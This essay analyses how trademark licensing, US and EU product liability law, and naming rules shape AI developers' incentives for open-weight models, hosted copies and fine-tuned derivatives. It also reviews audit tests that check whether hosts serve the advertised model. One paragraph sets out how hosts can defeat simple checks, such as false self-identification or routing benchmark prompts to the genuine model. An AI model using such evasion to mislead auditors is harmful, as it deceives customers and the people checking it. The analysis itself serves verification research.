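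An American trademark owner can usually inspect enough to keep its mark without a court treating it as a manufacturer. Barcamerica could probably have kept its wine trademark by having an expert taste enough bottles each year, which is far less involvement than supplying designs, components and managers, as Otis did. Franklyn doubts that trademark law requires an owner to provide manufacturing specifications or ensure safety.

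Tasting the wine is a poor model for checking AI. The most useful oversight would probably include writing safety tests, reviewing the system prompt and blocking the launch until the product passed, which looks more like taking part in design. In a companion article, Franklyn proposed treating a licensor as the equivalent of a manufacturer if it sets safety standards or product warnings. A court that agreed could hold a developer liable because the developer had supervised its licensee well.

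Suppose IBM licenses its name to a small health company for a chatbot that has a 3% chance of causing injuries worth $50 million in damages. Inspections costing $200,000 would reduce the chance to 1%. The health company has no money, so IBM would pay all the damages if it were liable. Suppose also that IBM had no part in the chatbot's design and that an American court would treat the inspections as substantial participation.

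| | IBM does not inspect | IBM inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of inspections | $0 | $200,000 |
| Expected damages under the Third Restatement | $0 | $500,000 |
| Total under the Third Restatement | $0 | $700,000 |
| Expected damages under the European rule | $1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Total under the European rule | $1.5 million | $700,000 |

The inspections cost $200,000 and prevent $1 million of expected harm. Under the European rule, they leave IBM $800,000 better off, so it would carry them out, but under the American rule, IBM is $700,000 better off if it doesn't inspect.

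Concern for its reputation could still lead IBM to inspect. If everyone blamed IBM for a failure, cutting the chance of one by two percentage points would be worth $700,000 to it once the profit at stake (*L*) reached $35 million. If the court did not count inspections as participation, IBM would need to recover only their cost, and $10 million at stake would be enough. In this example, the prospect of liability for supervising means that IBM must have three and a half times as much profit at stake before inspecting is worthwhile.

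The numbers leave out other reasons to inspect, including the risks of losing the trademark and facing a negligence claim. IBM could also require the health company to carry insurance. So American law can, though not always, make a licensor better off not inspecting when the licensee is poor, little brand value is at stake and the useful checks resemble design work.

The European rule also has a drawback, because a developer might refuse to lend its name if doing so made it liable for another company's mistakes. The health company could then sell the same chatbot under its own name, and patients would be less likely to connect a failure with IBM.

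### Europe's new rules for software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. Lawyers had disputed whether software was a product under the 1985 directive. The new directive treats a provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It also treats a company as a manufacturer if the company presents itself as one by putting its name or trademark on the product. The preamble extends this to a company that authorises someone else to use its name.

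An injured person can also sue the maker of a defective component. If a hospital chatbot gives a dangerous answer because of a fault in Granite, IBM could be liable even if its name appears nowhere on the product. Its name matters most when the fault lies elsewhere, for example in the health company's system prompt. IBM could normally argue that its component was sound, but that argument doesn't protect it if it is treated as the manufacturer of the whole chatbot because its name is on it.

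A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and either creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals might well qualify. The company can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its modification did not affect, but this could be difficult with a neural network because further training may change weights throughout the model.

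The original manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control, and "control" includes authorising or consenting to the modification. Granite's Apache licence expressly allows modification, which a claimant could argue is consent to every derivative. IBM could reply that giving strangers general permission is very different from approving a particular change. The preamble gives that reply some support, since under it a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of other components merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. The text does not settle whether the same applies to modifications.

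Open-weight developers may also have a broader defence. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the company can be liable for its defects, but the original developer cannot. This exclusion would protect someone who shares a model as a hobby. IBM's position is less clear, because the directive also covers products that businesses give away. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a small software maker's guide to the new law, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would qualify for the exclusion, but is not certain. It is also debatable whether published weights count as openly shared source code when the training data and methods remain private.

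Under the directive, developers and deployers cannot use contract terms to exclude their liability to an injured person, so disclaimers in a developer's API terms would not defeat the claim. The directive also eases the burden of proof. Claimants must still prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, they need only show that it is likely. The court must then presume it unless the company proves otherwise. The preamble gives having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty.

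Any natural person injured by a defective product has a right to compensation, even if they never bought it. This partly fills the gap in reputational incentives, since companies seem to lose little business when they harm people who aren't their customers.

Many AI failures nevertheless fall outside the rules. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not purely professional, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy, although other laws may. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent loses the customer's money. A bank's assistant is much more likely to lose money than to injure someone. The directive also excludes "information"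 from the definition of a product, so a company might argue that a chatbot's wrong answer about a drug dose is information rather than a software defect.

Some European politicians want further rules. The EU considered a separate AI Liability Directive but has since withdrawn it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

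The 2024 directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a correction to the original text moved this date from 9 December. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, though a substantially modified version counts as new. Governments also have to write the directive into national law. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only first steps and five had made no visible progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, according to Januschewsky, while Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December.

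National versions will differ in places. Manufacturers normally have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This could help a developer whose model behaves in a way nobody anticipated, but Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence.

### A developer's name on another company's chatbot

If a health company calls its chatbot "Granite Health" with IBM's permission and the chatbot injures a patient, whether IBM is liable in the United States depends largely on what it supplied besides the name.

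If the chatbot runs on someone else's model and IBM provided only the name, IBM is in much the same position as Ridge. A court that followed *Hernandez* would not hold IBM strictly liable, but one that applied Washington's test would ask what a reasonable patient could infer from the name and the advertising, and IBM might lose.

If the chatbot runs on IBM's own model, IBM looks more like Otis. It designed the part that produces the answers, and it may have helped the health company fine-tune and test it. That is a good argument for substantial participation, but it is not conclusive, because Otis had worked on the escalator that injured Kevin Lou, whereas IBM trained a general model before anyone had thought of this chatbot. A judge could decide that supplying a component is not the same as designing the finished product. The claimant might also have to prove that the chatbot is a product.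 Section 400 refers to a "chattel", meaning a movable physical thing, and the cases that developed the rule concerned objects such as forklifts and canned milk.

A patient in the European Union would have an easier case under the new directive. IBM would probably count as a manufacturer alongside the health company because it authorised the use of its name, whichever model the chatbot used. The patient would still have to show a defect and a covered injury, but not that IBM was involved in the software. If IBM paid, it could try to recover the money from the health company, but it would recover little if that company were insolvent.

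A less prominent credit is harder to classify. If the health company called its product "CareChat" and wrote "powered by IBM Granite" underneath, patients might think IBM supplied only one component. But Philips was liable for a coffee machine that also bore Saeco's logo, so another name on the product does not necessarily protect IBM. Neither the Philips case nor the Ford case decides whether a credit for one component presents its maker as the manufacturer of the whole product.

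When a host truthfully advertises "Granite" but has no trademark licence, it is hard to call IBM the apparent manufacturer of the host's service, because IBM has neither put its name on the service nor authorised anyone else to do so. IBM did make the weights, however, and in Europe its liability for a fault in them could depend on whether it released them as part of a commercial activity.

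## Open weights run by other companies

A host that advertises IBM's Granite usually claims to run the weights unchanged. Even if it does, its service can behave differently from IBM's own, and a customer who gets bad answers may conclude that IBM made a bad model. IBM's name therefore works better as a bond when someone can tell whether the model or the host is at fault.

### How one model can give different results

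In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the same competition mathematics problems to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, through eleven hosts. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported that median scores ranged from 93.3% at six of the hosts to 36.7% at CompactifAI. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, so its customers had some warning. Microsoft's Azure scored 80% because it was running old software that ignored the setting for how hard the model should reason and treated every request as "medium". Microsoft fixed the fault, and within days Azure was also scoring 93.3%.

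Hosts can also introduce errors by formatting conversations incorrectly. Their software has to arrange the messages in exactly the format that the model learned in training. An engineer describes one such failure in *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a free program that many hosts use to run models. The engineer tested Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something such as search the web. On the same test, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls and the vLLM copy made 218, although nobody had changed the weights. The main cause was that vLLM left out a marker that shows where the model's reply begins, so the model continued the user's text instead of answering.

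Many hosts save money by storing the weights at lower precision, which may do little harm. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that an 8-bit copy of Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a test of general knowledge, against 78.2% for the original. A host can also add its own system prompt. A developer's filters are usually separate programs that don't come with the weights, so a host without filters may pass on answers the developer's own service would have blocked.

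In the worst case, a seller uses a model's name for a different model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, mostly closed ones, often to people in countries where the developer doesn't sell. They tested eight models at each of three sellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers did not match the "fingerprint" of the advertised model. At two of the sellers, "GPT-5" looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. What the sellers called Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service.

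Zhang and colleagues say that this damages the developers' reputations. That is plausible, but they measured the sellers' answers, not the effect on the developers' business. OpenAI would at least have a good trademark claim against someone who sold another model as GPT-5.

### Testing a host from outside

Cai and colleagues state the problem formally. Let *P*ₛₚₑ꜀(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the advertised model gives the answer *y* to the prompt *x*, and let *P*ₐ꜀ₜᵤₐₗ(*y* | *x*) be the probability for whatever the host is really running. The host is honest if

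*P*ₐ꜀ₜᵤₐₗ(*y* | *x*) = *P*ₛₚₑ꜀(*y* | *x*)

for every prompt that users might send. An auditor cannot see either probability directly and has to judge from a sample of answers. With an open-weight model, the auditor can at least run a genuine copy for comparison.

The obvious tests of whether a host is running the genuine model are easy to defeat. Asking the model for its name reveals nothing about its size or precision, and the host can use a system prompt to make it give a false name. A host can also recognise questions from a well-known benchmark and send only those to the genuine model. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained to distinguish a model's writing from that of its 8-bit copy did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of two batches of answers worked better on large models, but lost nearly all its power when the host used the cheaper version for only a fifth of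 requests.

Some services report the probability the model gave to each word of its output. Cai and colleagues consider these probabilities the strongest evidence available from software, but a host can stop reporting them.

The definition also wrongly counts any difference as dishonest, since hosts can reasonably choose different settings. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to genuine models and found that two leading text-based tests wrongly rejected them 67% and 53% of the time. Researchers had earlier used the first test on 31 commercial services offering Llama models and flagged 11. Some of those 11 may have been honest hosts that had added a system prompt.

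Wang and colleagues instead look at which tools a model prefers. They offer it several tools that would do the same job, such as three email services, and record its choices over many trials. This method told apart all 630 pairs of different models and wrongly rejected only 7% of genuine models with added system prompts. It is a good way to check which model is running, but a system prompt that encourages reckless medical advice could leave the model's choice of email service unchanged. A hosted model can therefore pass this test and still behave very differently from the developer's own service.

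### API-TAIL

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (October 2026) address honest variation more directly. They reason that a host's settings make all its answers slightly more or less predictable, whereas occasionally substituting another model produces individual answers that stand out.

The auditor sends the host 200 ordinary prompts and runs each answer through a genuine copy of the advertised model. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the answer, the genuine model gives the probability that it would have written that token next. The negative logarithm of this probability is the token's surprisal, *s*, which is high when the token is unlikely. The auditor compares it with *H*, the average surprisal to expect if the genuine model had been writing, and combines the differences over the whole answer:

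*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) ÷ √(Σ*σ*²),

where *σ*² is the variance of each token's surprisal. Suppose an answer has a total surprisal of 60 when the genuine model's own writing would average 42, with a standard deviation of 5. Its score is (60 − 42) ÷ 5 = 3.6. Answers that the genuine model could easily have written score near zero.

Next, the auditor allows for the host's settings. The most important is temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. A high temperature would raise the score of every answer, so the auditor recalculates the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and uses the temperature that brings their total closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that all the answers share.

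Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. Even a genuine copy of the model will produce a few, by chance or because of unusual settings. To decide how many to allow, Mei and colleagues ran genuine copies under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, lower precision, a default system prompt and penalties for repeating words. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of honest audits stayed within, and they used the highest of these counts as the limit. The limit was between five and eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and answer length. The auditor flags any host that exceeds it.

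The researchers tried the test on 26 ordinary services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma 4 31B. The false-alarm rate was 6.9% at the worst service and far lower at most of the others. The results depended heavily on which settings they counted as legitimate. When they left out repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits on short answers.

The detection test mixed real answers from cheaper models into answers from the genuine model. The table gives the chance of catching, with 200 requests, a host that substitutes another model for Qwen3.8-27B in 10% of its answers.

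| Substitute model | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

For Gemma, the test had at least an 89% chance of catching each substitute. Two older tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same legitimate settings, had no chance of catching the main substitutes on short answers. An audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so a customer, a journalist or the developer could easily afford to run one every month.

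However, an honest host audited every month would have about a 58% chance of at least one false accusation in a year, assuming the worst false-alarm rate of 6.9% and independent monthly results. The test is therefore better suited to choosing which hosts to investigate than to publishing a list of cheats.

It also misses some changes. As the table shows, it can fail completely when the substitute is the model's previous release, catching at most 7% of hosts even when a quarter of the answers were substitutes. Copies stored at only 4 bits passed the test when answers were short. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) distinguished services that offered one model at different precisions, almost perfectly for a large Qwen model and less reliably for one from DeepSeek. But the services also belonged to different hosts, so differences other than precision may explain the result.

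One host that openly adds its own system prompt failed API-TAIL in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. Whether this counts as a false alarm depends on what a customer expects from a model offered under that name. The audits would probably miss the absence of a safety filter, because their prompts were ordinary conversations, code and mathematics, which a filter would seldom block. API-TAIL also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models.

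### Moonshot's checks on its hosts

Moonshot has more reason than most developers to care how hosts run its models. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and publishing weights lets a developer reach users through other companies' machines, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Users complained that Kimi K2 made mistakes in tool calls, and Moonshot found that results varied widely between hosts. It responded with its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test that compares hosts with Moonshot's own service.

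Moonshot sends each host 4,000 requests and checks whether the model makes a tool call in the same cases as on the official service. If *P* is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, and *R* is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made, the score is

*F*₁ = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

Model output is partly random, so even repeated runs of K2 Thinking on Moonshot's own service agree only about 76% of the time. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 73%. It also measures how many of the host's tool calls follow the required format, since other programs can't use malformed calls.

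In November 2025, nine of the eleven outside hosts serving K2 Thinking passed the first check. On format, Moonshot and the host Fireworks both scored 100%, but five hosts scored below 90%. At Google's cloud service, about one call in seven was malformed. A host's results with one model also did not reliably predict its results with another. In tests on the same day, DeepInfra got every call right with an earlier version of K2 but only 87% with K2 Thinking.

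With that earlier version, four hosts scored between 72% and 73% on format. Two free serving programs that Moonshot tested, vLLM and SGLang, scored 76% and 73%, so these hosts may have been using similar software unmodified. According to the investigation on vLLM's blog, vLLM lacked two features of Moonshot's own service, which may explain the scores. An "Enforcer" prevents the model from calling tools that the user has not offered, and the service also tidies up old tool calls before the model sees them. Part of the reliability that customers attributed to Kimi K2 therefore came from this extra software.

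The investigation also shows that a developer can reduce its hosts' failures even though it does not run their machines. Moonshot changed the formatting files that it distributes with the weights, and the number of valid calls on vLLM rose from 218 to 1,007. In the incentive test, Δ*p* is therefore well above zero for faults of this kind.

*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains why Moonshot later expanded the project. Moonshot had concluded that the more hosts run the weights, "the less controllable the quality becomes", and it feared that users who could not tell a weak model from a badly run one would stop trusting open models. The new version has six checks, which cover the host's settings, reading text in images, understanding pictures, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Together they take about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot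 also lets hosts test new models before release and promises a public leaderboard.

The six checks focus on faults that paying customers would notice. None tests whether a host's copy still refuses dangerous requests. This makes sense if Moonshot is protecting its reputation, because companies seem to lose little when they harm outsiders.

Moonshot also has a conflict of interest, because it competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own service as the standard. In its newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot tells readers that the official service gives "a major performance boost" on tool calls. However, it has published the scoring program and half of the test questions, so a host that disputes its result can repeat much of the test. OpenAI also supplies a compatibility test with gpt-oss, according to Willison, but hosts run it themselves.

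Publishing scores only influences hosts that care about them. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it also required any host that earns more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially (Willison, 2026). The newsletter Interconnected calls that limit "comically low" because nearly every cloud platform exceeds it. Moonshot may mainly want a share of the hosts' revenue, but it could use such agreements to require hosts to pass its tests. IBM gave up this leverage when it released Granite under the Apache licence.

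The Moonshot AI licence also requires very large products built on K3 to display the model's name prominently, unless they get the model from Moonshot or from "certified inference partners". This exemption makes certification more valuable to hosts, since some of their customers will want to avoid the display rule. It also makes users less likely to see the name "Kimi K3" when the model runs at a certified host, even though Moonshot probably has the most control over quality there.

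### Whether an AI agent can have a reputation

In *Dissociative Identity*, published in May 2026, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek argue that reputation cannot govern AI agents at all. They list eight conditions for a reputation system. The holder of the reputation must keep the same identity, behave consistently and deal with people repeatedly. Both sides must remember what happened. Others must be able to observe the behaviour and learn from any punishment. Losing a good name must harm the holder, and getting a new one must be difficult.

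People meet most of these conditions because they each have one body and cannot easily escape their past. An AI agent combines a model, a system prompt, tools and stored memory, and its operator can replace any of these while keeping the agent's name. The model's weights stay fixed during use, so it learns nothing lasting from a bad rating. If the name gets a bad reputation, the operator can delete the agent and start an identical copy under a new name within seconds. Hu and colleagues conclude that ratings attach to a name while the system behind it changes. An operator could earn a good record with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one without disclosing it.

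A natural reply is that a reputation bond is meant to influence the company rather than the model. The company remembers its customers, dislikes losing money and cannot easily become a different company. Hu and colleagues partly agree. They say that corporate reputation works because shareholders, managers and employees suffer when a company does badly, and that punishing an agent's operator works while the operator can be identified. They expect punishing operators to become harder as chains of delegation lengthen and some agents end up with nobody responsible for them.

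The reply is convincing for IBM and large hosts such as Microsoft, but less so for unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of these, 15 of them run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. Such sellers can abandon a name with a bad reputation almost as easily as an agent's operator can.

Even with a solid company behind it, the name has to refer to something definite. If "Granite 3.1" means one thing at a careful host and another at a careless one, customers learn little about IBM's work from a bad experience at the second. Either way they react, the bond weakens. They might blame IBM for everything. If this creates a 5% chance each year that some host's mistake will destroy the $10 million premium from the earlier example, the bond is worth about $63 million instead of $100 million, and IBM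 can't recover the difference with any amount of safety training. Or customers might give IBM the benefit of the doubt, which would make its safety training less likely to pay for itself.

The reply works only if a name refers to a fixed version that outsiders can check. Open weights make it easy to fix the version, because the file does not change after someone downloads it, but a host's customers never see the file. Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can prove to a customer which program and weights a machine is running. In their test, this reduced output by less than 3% when the machine handled 64 requests at once. Customers would have to trust the chip's maker instead of the host. Hosts would also have to agree to use the hardware, and a dishonest host has no reason to do so unless customers insist.

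Hu and colleagues propose a similar scheme for agents, which would tie an agent's identity to its exact configuration. A change to the model, prompt, tools or memory would reset the agent's reputation and trigger a new evaluation. They admit that it is unclear how small a change should count. A host would lose its record each time it fixed a bug if every software update counted, but if only the weights did, Azure could have kept its record while ignoring its customers' reasoning setting. Mei and colleagues had to make the same kind of decision when they chose which settings an honest host may use, as did Moonshot when it set its pass mark at 73%.

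Hu and colleagues' argument applies in one respect more strongly to closed models than to open ones, because a developer can update a closed model without changing its name, and outsiders have no original to compare it with. With an open model such as Granite 3.1, anyone who doubts a host's copy can download the original and compare them.

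## Fine-tuned derivatives and the names they carry

IBM has even less control over a derivative of Granite than over a hosted copy. A careful host tries to run the model exactly as IBM released it, while the maker of a derivative sets out to change it, and further training can remove safety behaviour whether or not the maker intends it. IBM also cannot recall weights it has published.

It is unclear how much harm modified models have caused. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of a modified model causing concrete harm "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that it is hard to prove a modification caused the harm, and that reporters tend to cover the misuse without asking whether anyone had altered the model. A derivative's name affects how easily people can connect misuse to a modification.

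### Three rules for the name

A developer can require derivatives to carry the original name, as Meta does with Llama, or forbid them from using it, as Mozilla does with heavily altered versions of Firefox. It can also let makers choose their own names and say truthfully what their models are based on, which is roughly the position under Granite's Apache licence. Under a rule like Mozilla's, makers can usually disclose a model's origin too, but they don't have to.

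Suppose a small software firm fine-tunes IBM's Granite model on clinical notes and sells the result to clinics. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about ibuprofen, and the assistant replies that the two are safe together, although the combination can cause serious bleeding. Granite may always have given this answer, in which case IBM could have caught the fault before release. Or Granite may have given a warning until the firm's training on terse notes taught it to leave the warning out, and only the firm was in a good position to prevent that.

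If the firm has to call its product "Granite Medical", patients and clinics will probably blame IBM for a mistake, whichever company made it. The firm then loses less through its own carelessness, much as a franchisee with a dirty kitchen shares the damage with the whole restaurant chain.

Suppose a firm fine-tunes IBM's Granite and the product gives a wrong answer. If the firm isn't allowed to use IBM's name, calls the product "CareNotes" and never mentions Granite, the firm takes the blame. That is fair if its training caused the mistake. But if the fault came from Granite, IBM avoids the blame, and the makers of other Granite derivatives don't learn that their products may give the same wrong answer.

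If the product is called "CareNotes, fine-tuned from Granite 3.1", the patient will probably still blame the firm. But the clinic's technical staff, or a reporter, can ask the original Granite the same question a few dozen times. If it also approves the ibuprofen, IBM owes an explanation. If it gives a warning every time, the firm's training is the more likely cause of the bad answer.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects IBM's incentives. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a serious failure that began in Granite and a 6% chance of one that began in the firm's training. IBM loses its $100 million reputation bond if it is blamed for either. It could spend $1 million on medical testing that would cut the first risk to 2%.

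| Name on the product | Chance that IBM is blamed for its own fault | Chance that IBM is blamed for the firm's fault | What the testing saves IBM | IBM's expected loss from the firm's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Medical | 80% | 80% | $1.6 million | $4.8 million |
| CareNotes, origin not mentioned | 5% | 5% | $0.1 million | $0.3 million |
| CareNotes, fine-tuned from Granite 3.1 | 60% | 10% | $1.2 million | $0.6 million |

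The testing is worth its cost under both the compulsory name and the truthful statement, but IBM loses eight times as much from the firm's mistakes when IBM's name is on the product. The truthful statement has this advantage only if somebody makes the comparison. If nobody does, and IBM is equally likely to be blamed for either kind of fault, say 35% of the time, the testing saves only $0.7 million and IBM would skip it.

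If the maker of a derivative decides whether to name the base model, a firm that expects Granite's name to attract customers will mention it, but one that has made the model worse, or wants to appear to have built its own, has reason not to. A developer could address this by requiring a credit outside the product's name. Meta requires such a credit and also requires its model's name in the product's name.

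### What the Llama licence requires

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike reproduces Meta's Llama 3.1 licence in the *Legal Notices* for one of its products. According to that copy, anyone who distributes Llama, a derivative of it, or a product or service containing either must "prominently display" the words "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama to create or improve another model must also put "Llama" at the beginning of that model's name, but only if they release it.

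The credit can go on a website, user interface, blog post or "about" page, or in product documentation. CrowdStrike puts it on the legal page, above the licence. Few users are likely to read that page, although an investigator could find it after a serious failure. So the credit probably helps experts trace a fault more than it shapes what customers think of Meta.

The naming rule applies to models trained on Llama's outputs as well as to fine-tuned versions of Llama. Suppose a hospital group uses Llama to generate 100,000 sample answers, then trains a small model on them, starting from random weights. If the group releases that model, its name must begin with "Llama", even though it contains none of Meta's weights.

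Meta's previous licence, for Llama 3, required the credit "Built with Meta Llama 3" and a name beginning with "Llama 3". *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* suggests that Meta may have dropped its own name from the credit to distance itself slightly and make Llama look more like a community project. Dropping the number may matter more for safety, because a clinic that reads about a fault in Llama 3.1 can't tell from the name "Llama Medical" whether its assistant is affected. Anyone who distributes copies of Llama 3.1 itself must include a text file that gives the version, but a clinic using the assistant through a web page won't see that file.

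Under the licence, the maker owns its changes, takes the model "as is" and bears the risks of using it. It must also cover Meta's costs if a third party sues Meta over the maker's use of Llama. Any goodwill the maker earns for the Llama name belongs to Meta. Meta can use a contract to pass its legal costs to a maker that can pay them, but not to pass on damage to its reputation.

### Whether Meta is lending its name without control

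An owner can lose its trademark through naked licensing. The Llama licence grants trademark rights only for complying with its naming rule. "Built with Llama" seems to fall under a general exception for customary descriptions, and a company could probably make that statement without a licence if it is true. So the risk to the trademark comes mainly from names such as "Llama Medical".

This is arguably naked licensing, because Meta makes strangers use its mark on models it has never seen. The licence sets no standard of accuracy or safety for those models, does not require samples and gives Meta no right to inspect or approve anything. The maker alone decides whether Llama suits its purpose. The Freecycle Network lost its name in similar circumstances. It had no right to inspect the local group, and the condition it set had nothing to do with quality. Disputes under Meta's licence go to California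 courts, and the federal appeals court for that region decided both the Freecycle case and the one about Leonardo Da Vinci wine.

Meta would have some good replies. Its contract is far more detailed than the Freecycle founder's email. Makers must follow its brand guidelines and acceptable use policy, and Meta can end the licence of anyone who doesn't. The policy for Llama 4, reproduced by the licence database AboutCode, requires makers to tell end users about any known dangers of their systems. It also forbids them to present the output of tools designed for unlawful or harmful purposes as associated with Meta or Llama 4. Meta could add that it supplies the main ingredient, as Dawn did with its doughnut mix, and that Dawn kept its registration despite fairly thin supervision. People who choose models on Hugging Face may also take "Llama" at the front of a name to mean that the model was built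 from Llama, not that Meta approved it, in which case the name wouldn't mislead them.

The duty to disclose known dangers is weaker than it looks, because a maker that never tests its model may not know of any. The argument about the ingredient is better, but it doesn't work for a model trained only on Llama's outputs. Meta requires such a model to carry the Llama name even though it contains none of the ingredient. Similarly, Dawn let a baker sell doughnuts made from another company's mix in Dawn packaging, and this counted against Dawn. It is uncertain how a court would weigh these points, particularly since the challenger would have to meet a demanding standard of proof.

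Meta could make its position safer by adding a quality standard to the licence, testing a sample of the most popular Llama derivatives each year and withdrawing the name from those that fail. This would also make the name more informative to a clinic choosing between derivatives.

The naming rule creates a different risk for Meta in the European Union. Under the 2024 product liability directive, a company can count as a product's manufacturer if it authorises someone else to put its name on the product, and Meta goes further by requiring "Llama" in the model's name. Meta could answer that "Llama" describes the model's origin and does not present Meta as its maker. If that defence failed, Meta would have to rely on the maker's promise to cover Meta's costs, which is worth little from a small firm with no insurance.

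### What enforcement removes

If the maker of a dangerous derivative ignores Meta's terms, Meta can use a trademark claim to make them drop the name, but the model can stay online under a different name.

A claim under the licence goes further, because anyone whose licence Meta ends must delete Llama and stop using it. The maker of a derivative still owns its changes, but they are of little use without Meta's weights. Meta would often have grounds to act, because developers' terms typically prohibit disabling safeguards, according to Williams and colleagues.

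But the duty to delete applies only to that maker. Other people may already have downloaded the derivative, and Meta would have to find each of them and show that they had broken the terms too. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, Meta would have to rely on the contract, and someone who got the file from a stranger might deny having agreed to it.

A site that distributes models can remove a harmful derivative faster than a court can, though not always consistently. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had taken down one derivative stripped of its safeguards while others from the same uploader remained available.

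Enforcement is therefore more likely to remove the name, and perhaps the easiest place to download the model, than every copy of the model. This protects the developer's reputation, but users of a renamed copy are no safer and may not know that it came from Llama.

### Testing a model's ancestry

When a developer hides where a model came from, other people may still be able to identify its parent from the weights. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they learned from the same text. Fine-tuning typically changes the weights only a little, so a derivative remains measurably close to its parent.

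In 2025 Sally Zhu and colleagues published a way to turn this closeness into a statistical test. A language model contains many internal units whose order is arbitrary, since someone could shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing any of its answers. If two models are unrelated, the order of the units in one gives no information about their order in the other. The test measures how similar the two sets of weights are, shuffles the units in one model many times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If *k* of *n* shuffled copies are at least as similar as the real pair, the probability of seeing such a close match by chance is

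*p* = (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1).

If none of 999 shuffles produces a match as close as the real one, *p* is 1 in 1,000. Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. A maker could defeat the shuffle-based test by shuffling the units before release, so the researchers also designed a test that first works out which units correspond. This second test could also show which parts of a larger Llama model Meta had reused to build a smaller one.

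A clinic that uses CareNotes over the internet doesn't have its weights, so it has to compare answers instead. Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena developed a test for this situation, also in 2025. It checks whether the suspect model's outputs agree with the supposed parent's significantly more often than unrelated models' outputs do. On two collections with more than 600 models between them, the test found 80–90% of the true derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest model had 4 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards, so the results may not hold for the models behind most products.

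An error rate of 5–10% is too high for a public accusation but low enough to justify asking the maker questions. Tests on weights are stronger evidence, but they would not reveal that the hospital group had trained its model from scratch on Llama's answers. Meta would struggle to enforce that part of its naming rule unless the group admitted doing so.

These tests raise the chance that somebody traces a derivative to its developer (*a* in the incentive test), but they do not show who caused a failure. If CareNotes turns out to be a Granite derivative, somebody still has to check how the original Granite answers questions about warfarin and ibuprofen.

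### A derivative with two companies' names

The Saudi company HUMAIN (2026) credited the developer when it announced the Arabic-language model humain-m3 in September. The headline called it "Developed by MiniMax", a Chinese AI company. The model builds on MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model from June. Its name keeps the "m3" but replaces "MiniMax" with the name of the customer, HUMAIN.

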